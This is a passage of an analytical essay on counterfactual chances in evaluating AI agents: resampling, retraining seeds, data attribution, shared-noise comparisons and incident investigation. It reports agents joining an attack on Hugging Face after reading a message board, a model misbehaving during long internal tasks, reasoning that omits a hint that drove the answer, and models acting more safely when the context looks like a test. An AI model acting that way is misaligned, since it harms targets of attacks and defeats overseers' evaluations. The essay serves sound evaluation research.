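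The branch point matters most when the evaluator also changes something earlier, such as the prompt. Suppose the agent reads the line about tidying, writes a plan to clear out old files, issues the command to delete this one, and the file disappears. The evaluator removes the line and resamples from three places.

| What the evaluator keeps of the agent's response | Chance of deletion without the line |
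|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 |
| The plan | 0.70 |
| The plan and the command | 1 |

The figures for the later branch points are made up, but Macar and colleagues measured the same kind of effect. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They chose responses that gave this answer without mentioning the hint, removed the hint from the prompt, and kept more and more of the reasoning. The more reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence causing most of it.

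All three figures in the table could be accurate answers to "how likely was deletion without the line?" On Lewis's standard reading, the answer is 0.03. The operator writes the prompt before the agent responds, so the imagined history departs from the actual one before the agent has any plan to carry over. The 0.70 figure is the chance of deletion if the line is removed halfway through the response, after it has already shaped the plan. An engineer who wants to know whether editing the instructions would stop a running agent needs 0.70, while one rewriting the prompt for tomorrow needs 0.03. If a report says only that the agent "would have deleted the file 70% of the time without the line", neither engineer can tell whether the figure applies to them.

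## What the model would have done after a different training

Suppose the developers trained the agent on examples in which an assistant cleans up files. After the deletion, someone says that the agent would not have deleted the file if the developers had left those examples out. This claim is harder to assess than the one about the missing line. Removing the line leaves the policy unchanged, but training without the examples would have produced a different policy, and supposing that they were left out may not determine which one.

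### Where the randomness comes from

Training begins with random initial weights. The developers then feed the network batches of text in a random order and adjust the weights slightly after each batch. A new order can also change the sequences of text in those batches. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs in which the software shuffled the documents before packing them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed produced sequences that no other run contained.

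Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A sampler picks the words of these responses, so one lucky early response can change the weights and, through them, every later response.

Hardware is a fourth source of variation. The rounding differences that Thinking Machines found in a finished model's answers also occur during training, where each step builds on the last. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

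### Ten retrained models

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, treat a training run as a draw from a probability distribution over models. This gives a counterfactual chance with two levels. Let $D'$ be the altered training data, $\mu_{D'}(\theta)$ the probability that training on them produces the model $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ that model's chance of deleting the file when it gets the actual prompt. Then

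$$P(\text{deletion after training on } D') = \sum_\theta \mu_{D'}(\theta)\, p_\theta.$$

The counterfactual chance is the average, over all the models the altered training might have produced, of each model's own chance of the behaviour.

Very different collections of models can have the same average. Suppose the developers retrain the agent ten times without the clean-up examples. In one case, three of the new models always delete the file and seven never do. In the other, all ten delete it 30% of the time. If we count a deletion as 1 and a surviving file as 0, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

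$$\text{total variance} = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_\theta(1-p_\theta)}_{\text{within models}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_\theta}_{\text{between models}}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same identity to separate differences between test questions from randomness in a model's answers.

| | Three always, seven never | All ten 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
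| Average chance of deletion | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Variance within models | 0 | 0.21 |
| Variance between models | 0.21 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Running each model twice can distinguish the two cases. In the first case, a model's two runs always agree, whereas in the second they agree only 58% of the time. One run per model is not enough, since about three of the ten runs should end in deletion either way.

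The split also determines whether an evaluator needs more retrained models or more runs of each. With $M$ retrained models and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the estimated average is the between-model variance divided by $M$ plus the within-model variance divided by $MK$. If all the variance lies within models, a thousand runs of one retrained model give a standard error of about 0.014. If it all lies between models, a thousand runs of one model all give the same result, and reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes 84 retrained models.

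In the second case, the chance of deletion would have been 0.3 whichever model the training had produced. In the first, it would have been 1 or 0, depending on the model, and never 0.3. Lewis allowed for a chance that is indefinite in this way, because his account of causation requires only that the chance would have been *some* value far below the actual one. But three of the ten models have a chance above the actual 0.88. If all ten are equally close to actuality, even this weaker requirement is not met, and the deletion does not depend causally on the clean-up examples, although the file would have survived in seven of the ten retrainings without them.

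The average is a chance in Lewis's sense only before the altered training. If the random choices in training were genuinely a matter of chance, the chance of a later deletion would have been 0.3 in both cases just before the altered training began. By the end of that training, it would have moved to 1 or 0 in the first case and stayed at 0.3 in the second. "The chance without these data" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether we mean the chance before or after the altered training.

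### What happens when researchers repeat the training

Real models fall between the two cases, and where they fall depends on what the researchers measure. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), an early resource for studying this, is a set of 25 copies of the language model BERT that differ in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. Such copies matter because a training procedure can be underspecified, meaning that it can produce many models that do equally well on the developers' own test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues explained this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020).

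Van der Wal and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (learned weights), with ten random seeds each. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model that went wrong. Agreement on individual answers was much weaker, settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. So it may be possible to predict a retrained model's average score without being able to predict its answer to a given question.

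Fehlauer and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of some of these models. The models agreed most on common words and on function words such as "the", and least on rare words and on nouns and verbs. Larger models grew more alike late in training, but the smallest models ended about as far apart as they began.

Some abilities come close to the case of three models that always do something and seven that never do. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layers of a half-billion-parameter model with random weights and trained it further, using 80 seeds, on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Some of the resulting models scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. A model three times as large learned the format with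 every seed.

The split was sharper in small models that learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two grammatical rules. Most six-layer models learned the correct rule and got every test sentence right, but some learned the other rule and got every one wrong. In the multiple-choice experiment, the distribution of overall training loss across seeds, a measure developers usually watch, had a single smooth peak, with no sign of two groups.

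In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested when the ten-seed models learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The ability appeared abruptly, and at different points in training for different runs. All ten runs learned it at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. For an ability like this, what the model would have done depends on how long the altered training would have lasted.

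Larger models were more consistent in all three studies, but all the models tested were far smaller than current commercial ones. Zhao and colleagues found the split around the size at which models can barely learn the task, so large models might show it for abilities they can barely learn.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of the data with the effect of the training run in 150 models with a billion parameters each. The models come from three pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of text, followed by two separate runs of identical safety training on each pretrained model. The researchers recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful requests, then calculated how closely these patterns matched between pairs of models.

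| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but a different run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing both the run and the data made little more difference to which requests a model refused than changing the run alone. The data mattered more for how often a model refused overall. Differences between data collections accounted for about 49% of the variance in that rate, pretraining runs for 32%, and the seed of the later training for 19%, though the uncertainty ranges are wide. A claim that a model would have refused a particular request if it had learned from other data may therefore describe the chance outcome of one run.

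Results for later stages of training are mixed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the choice of 1,000 test questions could move a score by about 3.4 percentage points either way, but fine-tuning on the same data with different seeds produced variation roughly twice as large. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences between training methods that were too small for their test to detect. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs with the same reward but different seeds had effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of whether the model's behaviour depends on its reasoning. Each effect, including the negative one, was statistically significant within its own run.

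By contrast, the success rates in *MLToolBench* (2026) were 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% after three runs of reinforcement learning on a 35-billion-parameter model. All three runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so the rates show only how much results vary because of the last stage of training. Overall success also tends to vary less than any particular behaviour.

### The actual model was one draw too

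The agent that deleted the file also came from a single training run. Suppose the developers retrained it many times on the full data and found an average chance of deletion of 0.35, compared with 0.30 without the clean-up examples. The examples would then have added only 0.05 on average, and most of the gap between the actual agent's 0.88 and the 0.30 would be due to luck in the original run.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) avoids this mistake by comparing one average with another. It measures how much a training example $x$ improves a model's performance on that same example:

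$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[L(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[L(A(S'), x)\big]$$

Here $A(S)$ is the model trained on the data $S$, and $L$ is its accuracy on $x$. The first average is over random datasets that include $x$, and the second is over random datasets that don't. Both also average over the randomness in training, as *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) states.

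Lewis's account starts instead from the actual model's chance of deletion. This causes trouble if the actual training run was very unusual. Suppose nearly every other run, with or without the clean-up examples, would have produced a model with a 1% chance of deletion. If changing the data means drawing a new training run, then leaving out one irrelevant recipe would almost certainly have lowered the chance from 88% to 1%, and the recipe would look like a cause of the deletion. Adding one space to the prompt had a similar effect in Beckers's theory. To avoid treating the recipe as a cause, we have to compare averages, as the 2021 definition does, or hold the randomness of the original training fixed.

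Retraining usually takes too much computing for either approach. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment with ten models of seven billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 hours on an A100 chip. At that rate, the 84 models in the earlier calculation would take about 1.26 million hours. Even fine-tuning can take too much computing to repeat. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests 104 combinations of model and training data with only one seed for each, because more seeds would have needed far more computing. The counterfactual chance could still exist, just as a coin that nobody tosses can have a chance of landing heads, but we can check the coin's chance by tossing others like it, and we usually can't retrain enough models to do the same.

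Training-data attribution tries to predict the effect of removing examples without retraining. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that such methods should predict how the whole distribution of trained models would change. Their measure of an example's influence is

$$\text{influence}(z) = \Delta\big(m(\mu_{D}),\; m(\mu_{D \setminus z})\big),$$

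where $m(\mu_D)$ is the distribution of some measurement over models trained on the data $D$, $D \setminus z$ is the same data without $z$, and $\Delta$ is any way of comparing two distributions. One choice for $\Delta$ is the difference in means, which is what most earlier methods estimate. But if all ten models delete the file 30% of the time with an example, and without it three always do and seven never do, the difference in means is zero even though every model has changed.

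Mlodozeniec and colleagues found examples of this kind. In a small curve-fitting problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also applied their method to a handwritten-digit classifier to find training images whose removal would change the variance much more than the mean.

Their approach also explains why attribution methods' predictions often disagreed with the results when researchers tested them by removing one example and retraining once. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this test is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large collection barely shifts the distribution, so a single retrained model mostly reflects the randomness of its own training run.

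### Keeping the training seed

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, want to know how *this* model would have behaved with different data, and not how a newly trained model would behave on average. They split the error of any prediction $\hat f$ of a model's output $f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

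A better method can reduce the first part. The second part comes from the randomness of training, and no method that uses only the data can remove it. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data, which applies the shared-noise method to training. They give each deleted example a weight of zero but keep its place in the batch, so every other example is still used at the same step.

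They then calculate how the model's final output would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each training example, and use this to predict the effect of removing many examples at once. When they removed a random 1% of the data from an image classifier, their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining it, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

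So a fixed training seed can support a settled counterfactual, and an accurate prediction of it, but only in favourable conditions. One of these is that the random numbers generated from the seed still apply to the same parts of training after the data change. If the developers simply delete a document, the software may shuffle and pack the remaining text differently, so that each random number applies to something new. In reinforcement learning, once the altered data have changed the policy, the same sampling noise may produce different responses for the model to learn from.

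The arithmetic also has to be reproducible. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed and data. After identical safety training, the refusals of models from different runs with this seed had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from the same run. Reusing the seed therefore preserved very little of what made the original run distinctive. *Verde* (2025) describes routines that fix the order of arithmetic operations so that different chips give identical results, which would remove this source of variation.

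A small change in the data can grow during training even with perfect arithmetic. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. Removing one document from the first batches could have the same effect. The result would be settled, but we would learn little about the document from it, because removing some other document might have changed the model just as much. The story about Captain Maeve had the same weakness.

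Ilyas and Engstrom's accurate predictions are compatible with this, because their method requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight changes the result in a regular way. They note that many standard training procedures aren't smooth, although engineers can often build a smooth version. Kwok and colleagues found that sensitivity falls quickly as training goes on. A fixed seed is therefore more likely to help answer questions about fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model, than questions about pretraining.

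### Without these data, but with what instead?

The supposition is incomplete even with the seed fixed. Training without the clean-up examples could mean a shorter training run, more repetitions of the remaining examples, or different examples in their place. Lewis's ranking doesn't obviously make any one of these closest, and they can produce different models even with the same seed.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves. They trained one model with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary web text and another on the same text without most discussion of AI. The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, which they replaced by repeating some of the remaining ones. They then asked each model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in various imagined situations.

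| Training text | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Text about AI removed, other documents repeated | 31% |
| Ordinary web text plus invented documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

The figure fell from 45% to 31% when repeated documents replaced the text about AI. Given the last row, other replacements would probably have produced different figures. Tice and colleagues trained one model for each condition, using about 20,000 H100 hours per run, and their error bars measure how much the answers vary with the wording of the questions. The effect of a new training seed is unknown. Chance differences between runs seem unlikely to explain a fall to 9%, but they could account for some of the drop to 31%.

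It can also be unclear which data to remove. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) finds that removing one text may have little effect on a model's ability to reproduce it if near-copies remain in the data. The model might then still have been able to recite a page if any single copy had been removed, but not if all of them had been.

The effect of a set of examples can even depend on harmless data elsewhere in the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned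 Michael. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model learned to connect German with the name because the ordinary lists gave it a contrast. The model would not have answered in German if either Michael's lists or the ordinary lists had been left out, though nobody would think to blame the ordinary ones. An auditor who tested Michael's lists by training a model on them alone would find nothing wrong with them.

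## Which evaluation questions need more than chances

Many evaluations don't depend on the dispute about settled counterfactuals. To find out how much the line about tidying adds to the rate of deletions, an evaluator needs only the chance of deletion with the line and the chance without it. An investigator who asks whether the line made the difference on a particular day also needs to know how the outcome with the line is related to the outcome without it on a single occasion.

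A short calculation separates the two kinds of question. Let $a$ be the outcome with the line and $b$ the outcome without it, with 1 for deletion and 0 for survival, and let $g(a,b)$ be the quantity we want to average. Now change the coupling. Take a small probability $\varepsilon$ away from "deletes either way" and from "keeps either way", and add $\varepsilon$ to each of the two mixed cases. The chance of deletion stays the same in both conditions, but the average of $g$ changes by

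$$\varepsilon\,\big[g(1,0)+g(0,1)-g(1,1)-g(0,0)\big].$$

The two chances therefore determine the average only if the bracket is zero, which happens when $g$ is the sum of a part that depends on $a$ and a part that depends on $b$. The number of deletions the line adds, $a-b$, has this form. "The agent deleted the file and would have kept it without the line" does not, because it is 1 for one combination of $a$ and $b$ and 0 for the other three. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) cites Koch and Imai's 2025 proof of a generalization of this result to any number of options.

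### Bias and stated reasons

Tests of bias usually need only chances. Suppose a model screens job applications and recommends an interview for 40% of those with a man's name and 34% of otherwise identical ones with a woman's name. These rates establish the bias and show that women get six fewer interviews per hundred applications because of it. They don't show how many women would have got an interview under a man's name but didn't get one under their own. If there is a settled answer for each application, that number could be anything from 6 to 40 per hundred, because some women might get an interview only under a woman's name.

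Researchers test a model's stated reasons in a similar way. They add a hint to a question and check whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it, as Macar and colleagues did with the professor's favourite answer. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 20% of the time without a hint and 60% with it, and only a quarter of the responses that give this answer mention the hint. The hint triples the chance of the answer, but the written reasoning usually omits it. These rates are enough to conclude that the reasoning is a poor guide to what influences the model.

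Someone who accepts settled counterfactuals can infer a little more from the same numbers. At most a third of the responses with the wrong answer would have given it without the hint, so at least two-thirds depended on the hint. Since only a quarter mention the hint, at least 42% depended on it without mentioning it. The rates don't identify which responses these were.

If an evaluator ran each question once with the hint and once without, using fresh noise each time, 48% of the pairs would switch to the hinted answer when the hint was added and 8% would switch away from it. The effect of the hint is the difference, 40 points. An evaluator who counted only the switches to the hinted answer would find an influence even when the hint had no effect. For example, if the model gave that answer 20% of the time in both conditions, 16% of the pairs would still switch in each direction.

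### Comparing models with the same noise

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) imagine an evaluator who compares two models without knowing that they are identical copies. With separate sampling noise, each copy will get some questions right that the other gets wrong, and the evaluator may need many answers to conclude that they are equally good. If the copies share the noise, which in practice means running both with the same random seed, they give the same answers every time.

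Let $R_m(U)$ be the score of model $m$ when its sampler uses the noise $U$, and let $U'$ be a separate set of noise values. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Var}[R_m(U)-R_{m'}(U')] = \mathrm{Var}[R_m(U)-R_{m'}(U)] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[R_m(U),R_{m'}(U)].$$

The left side is the variance of the score difference with separate noise, and the first term on the right is the variance with shared noise. If the two models tend to succeed and fail with the same noise, the covariance is positive and sharing the noise makes the comparison more precise.

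Suppose two models have chances of 0.6 and 0.5 of getting a yes-or-no question right. With separate noise, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.24 + 0.25, or 0.49. With shared Gumbel-max noise, the better model succeeds whenever the worse one does, so their scores differ 10% of the time and the variance is 0.09. To estimate the average difference with a standard error of 0.02, an evaluator needs 1,225 pairs of answers with separate noise and 225 with shared noise. The average difference is 0.1 in both cases, because a difference of scores passes the test at the start of this section.

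The savings were smaller in practice, but still large. The researchers tested Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, along with three compressed versions of the largest, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. They asked each model every question ten times, with different seeds. On college computer science, shared noise reduced the number of samples needed to compare the two smaller models to within an average error of about 0.034 by 40%. For the most similar models, the reduction reached 75%. For very different models, the scores were almost uncorrelated, so sharing noise saved almost no samples.

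The method needs models with the same vocabulary and access to their next-token probabilities, which outsiders often don't have. And if an answer is a single token, anyone with those probabilities can read off the chance of a correct answer without sampling, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out for questions with two possible answers.

### Two rankings of the same three models

Shared noise can change the result when evaluators rank models by how often people, or a judge model, prefer one model's answer to another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two questions. Each question has two possible answers, one of which the user prefers. A model's win rate is how often it gives the preferred answer while its opponent gives the other one, averaged over both questions and both opponents.

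| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the preferred answer, question 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Chance of the preferred answer, question 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Average chance | 0.700 | 0.690 | 0.695 |
| Win rate with separate noise | 0.1545 | 0.15675 | 0.16225 |
| Win rate with shared noise | 0.0525 | 0.0225 | 0.0300 |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 ranks last with separate noise, but model 1 ranks first with shared noise. These rankings are based on exact probabilities, so more samples would not remove the disagreement.

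In this example, though, the disagreement comes entirely from how the win rate treats ties. It gives a model no credit when both answers are equally good, and sharing the noise produces many more ties. If a tie counts as half a win, both methods give the three models scores of 0.504, 0.496 and 0.500. This ranks model 1 first and model 2 last, the same order as their average chance of giving the preferred answer.

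Counting ties differently does not help when answers can have more than two levels of quality. Koch and colleagues describe three options, each with three equally likely scores that average 5: 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. If the scores are independent, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, so these comparisons give no consistent ranking. Suppose instead that the options are models that share their noise, and that three equally likely noise values give A, B and C the scores (9, 1, 5), (4, 8, 3) and (2, 6, 7). Each model has the same chances as before, but the coupling reverses every comparison, so that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each with probability 2/3.

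Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent advantage in existing tests may not be genuine because the randomness of its answers confounds it. That is a fair worry about a small sample, but with unlimited samples the luck averages out. The separate-noise win rate then measures how often a fresh answer from one model beats a fresh answer from another, which is what people encounter when they ask two chatbots the same question. The shared-noise win rate is how often swapping one model for the other would improve an answer if the noise stayed the same. That depends on the sampler, which users neither see nor care about. A company choosing one model to deploy usually wants the one with the best answers on average, and it can identify that model from each model's own chances if it can score quality. In the table, the shared-noise order happens to match the order by average quality,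 but the cycles show that this isn't guaranteed.

The effect on real models was modest. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the six Llama models' answers to 500 questions from a public chatbot site. The models ranked in the same order by estimated win rate whether the noise was separate or shared. With separate noise, the eight-billion-parameter model and its least compressed version were too close to tell apart, at 0.386 and 0.383. With shared noise, the original was clearly ahead, at 0.367 to 0.356.

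### Did the line make the difference?

For a single incident, lawyers and engineers often want the probability of necessity, the probability that the outcome depended on the cause. The table compares the deleted file with a case where the chances are closer together.

| View | Chances 0.88 and 0.03 | Chances 0.6 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled outcomes, coupling unknown | 96.6% to 100% | 16.7% to 83.3% |
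| Gumbel-max for a single choice, noise lost | 96.6% | 16.7% |
| Original noise saved | 0 or 100% | 0 or 100% |
| Beckers | 97% | 50% |
| Lewis, for genuine chance | No such probability, but survival would have had a 97% chance | No such probability, but survival would have had a 50% chance |

The choice of view hardly matters for the deleted file unless someone saved the noise, but it could decide a lawsuit in the other case. If a court asked whether the deletion would "more probably than not" have been avoided, the probability would be clearly below one half with the Gumbel-max sampler and exactly one half on Beckers's view.

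Two claims that a report on the deletion might make are therefore much more different than they look. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the agent's environment can check the claim about chances, "The line raised the chance of deletion from 3% to 88%", by running the agent with and without the line. But "Without the line, the deletion would not have happened" is about a single occasion, and on Lewis's theory it is false if the agent's choice was genuinely a matter of chance.

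The same problem arises when a company counts incidents. If the chance of losing a file is 0.6 with the line and 0.5 without it, removing the line would save about 100 files in a thousand runs on balance, which is all the company needs to know to decide whether to remove it. But if the company wants to compensate exactly those owners who would have kept their files without the line, it can infer from the chances only that there are between 100 and 500 of them, not who they are.

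### Incident investigations in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated independently, using roughly $400,000 of API credits for experiments. In the typical sequence METR describes, an agent came across an unsanctioned "message board" and then joined the attack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that also took part in the investigation, reports that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

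With transcripts like these, an investigator can measure counterfactual chances. The investigator can take an agent's context from just before it found the message board, remove the board, and let the agent continue many times. This gives the chance that the agent would have joined the attack without the board, but less information about the attack as a whole. If agents also post to the board, each agent's outcome becomes part of the others' contexts. To measure the chance that the attack would have happened at all, the investigator then has to rerun the whole group.

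OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the guardrails the company uses in production "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". This settled claim may be easier to establish than a claim about chances, though it sounds bolder. A guardrail of this kind reads what the agents did, which the transcripts already record. Running the guardrail on them shows whether it raises an alarm, without guessing what the agents might have done instead. (If the guardrail is itself a sampled model, whether it raises an alarm is also a matter of chance.) A claim that the guardrails would have prevented the incident would be much harder to support, because it depends on how the agents, and the people who received the alarm, would have acted afterwards.

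*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes another set of failures that month. OpenAI paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after the model misbehaved in new ways, then tested new safeguards by replaying the environments where it had gone wrong. Because the replays were random, they could show how much the safeguards lowered the rate of misbehaviour in those situations, but not that the safeguards would have stopped the original failures. An engineer deciding whether to restore access mainly needs the rate.

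Investigators outside the laboratories often lack the material for either kind of answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but that the EU had not yet described how to do one. It adds that public incident databases do not systematically record what investigators need to find causes, and usually leave out an agent's written reasoning. To rerun an agent, an investigator needs its full context, the model version, the decoding settings and the state of its environment. A settled answer about the original run also requires the sampling noise and the exact software.

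### Harm to people who would have been fine

Some people think that decisions, too, should depend on more than chances. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl 2022) starts with a drug trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug might have no effect on who dies, or it might save a tenth of the patients and kill another tenth. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, but a patient who wanted the drug only for its mild pain relief would care a great deal which was true.

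Their main example is a drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49% of patients recover with the drug and 21% without it. The figures are practically the same for men and women. When patients choose for themselves, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among men, the recovery rate is then 70% both for those who take it and for those who don't.

For men, these figures happen to determine exactly how many the drug saves and how many it kills. Men who choose the drug and recover make up 70% of 70%, or 49%, of all men. But if every man took the drug, only 49% would recover. So the men who avoid the drug would all die if they had to take it, although 70% of them recover when left alone. Similar reasoning shows that the men who choose the drug would all die without it. Mueller and Pearl conclude that the drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%. The women's choices imply that it saves 28% of women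 and kills none.

Mueller and Pearl think that a man therefore has a serious decision to make, while a woman should take the drug without hesitation. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor gives a death the drug causes three times the weight of a death it prevents. The drug kills 21% of men and saves 49%, and three times 21% is more than 49%, so the doctor withholds it from men. Then 21% of them recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

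Dawid and Senn are right that treating a man gives him the best chance of survival if the doctor knows nothing else about him. But the doctor can do better by asking each man whether he wants the drug. Men who want it can recover only if they take it, and the others can recover only if they don't, though 30% of each group die either way. If the doctor follows their preferences, 70% of the men will therefore recover, more than if the doctor treated all of them or none. Dawid and Senn accept that preferences should guide treatment where the doctor can observe them, and Mueller and Pearl argue that knowing who benefits and who is harmed helps researchers look for markers like this preference. Once someone finds the marker, the doctor can choose using the ordinary chances of recovery for men who want the drug and for men who don't.

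### Six chambers or seven

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, use the choice between a six-chamber and a seven-chamber gun to show what can happen when no marker could exist. The six-chamber gun is the default, with a 5/6 chance of survival, compared with 6/7 for the alternative. Suppose you follow a "do no harm" rule that gives a switch +0.5 if it saves your life and −1 if it kills you. With independent outcomes, the switch saves you with probability 6/42 and kills you with probability 5/42, so its expected value is

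$$0.5 \times \tfrac{6}{42} - \tfrac{5}{42} = -\tfrac{1}{21}.$$

The rule tells you to keep the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to work out the chance of survival with each gun first, then apply the rule to those two chances. Switching raises your chance of survival by 1/42 and has a value of 0.5 × 1/42, or 1/84, so you should switch. They contrast this with a snakebite that has two antidotes. The old one fails in the sixth of the population with a certain gene, and the new one fails in the seventh with a different, unrelated gene. The numbers are the same as for the guns, but particular people whom the old antidote would have saved would die with the new one, and they think a rule against harm can make sense here.

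Koch and colleagues reply that the original rule is coherent so long as we describe each option by what would happen under both choices. They also find a similar rule reasonable elsewhere. Suppose 5/6 of defendants released before trial would avoid rearrest, compared with 6/7 of those who must pay cash bail. A judge might still prefer release, because bail would lead to the rearrest of some people who would otherwise have stayed out of trouble. And they show that the remedy is ambiguous. With $y_0$ and $y_1$ for survival with the default and the alternative, we can write the rule as

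$$0.5\,(1-y_0)\,y_1 - y_0\,(1-y_1).$$

This agrees with the original whenever the outcomes are 0 or 1, but if we put in the chances 5/6 and 6/7, the answer is −1/21 again. So a rule for valuing definite outcomes doesn't determine how to value chances.

The ambiguity is real, but it is no reason to keep the six-chamber gun. The relevant question is whether the people who lose out have anything in common apart from bad luck. This is different from whether the outcome is settled, as an example from Gelman and Mikhaeil shows. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but it could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Each customer's fate is fixed in advance, but nothing relevant distinguishes the customers the switch would harm, and Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat their fates as random. Similarly, a recorded seed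 may settle which users get a bad answer without giving anyone a reason to protect those users in particular.

Developers face this choice when they replace a model. Suppose the old version solves 5/6 of the tasks in a test and the new one solves 6/7, but on a single run of each task the new version fails some that the old one solved. If the old version had a 5/6 chance of solving every task and the new one has a 6/7 chance, the failures are like the roulette case, and the developers should switch. If the old version always solved certain tasks that the new one never solves, the failures are like the snakebite case, and customers who rely on those tasks have a legitimate complaint. Running each task ten times with each version will usually show which case applies. The difference that matters for harm is between tasks, so measuring the chances for each task is enough to identify it.

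### When the model can tell that it is a test

All of this assumes that the chances an evaluator measures are the same as the chances in deployment. Testing a coin or a gun hardly changes its odds, but the probabilities a language model gives to actions depend on its context. If that context contains signs of a test, such as placeholder names or a suspiciously convenient secret, the model may give harmful actions a lower probability than it would in deployment.

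Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deleting a file when the text looks like a test and a 10% chance otherwise. If 80% of an evaluator's scenarios look like tests, the evaluator will measure a deletion rate of 2.8%. If nothing in real use looks like a test, the rate there will be 10%. Taking more samples would only make the 2.8% estimate more precise, and saving the sampling noise would only let the evaluator replay the same unrepresentative scenarios exactly.

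Evaluations can miss misbehaviour that appears in use. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. That doesn't show that the model recognised the evaluations. OpenAI points out that persistence over a long task gives a model more opportunities for unwanted actions, and the tests may have lacked the situations that caused trouble.

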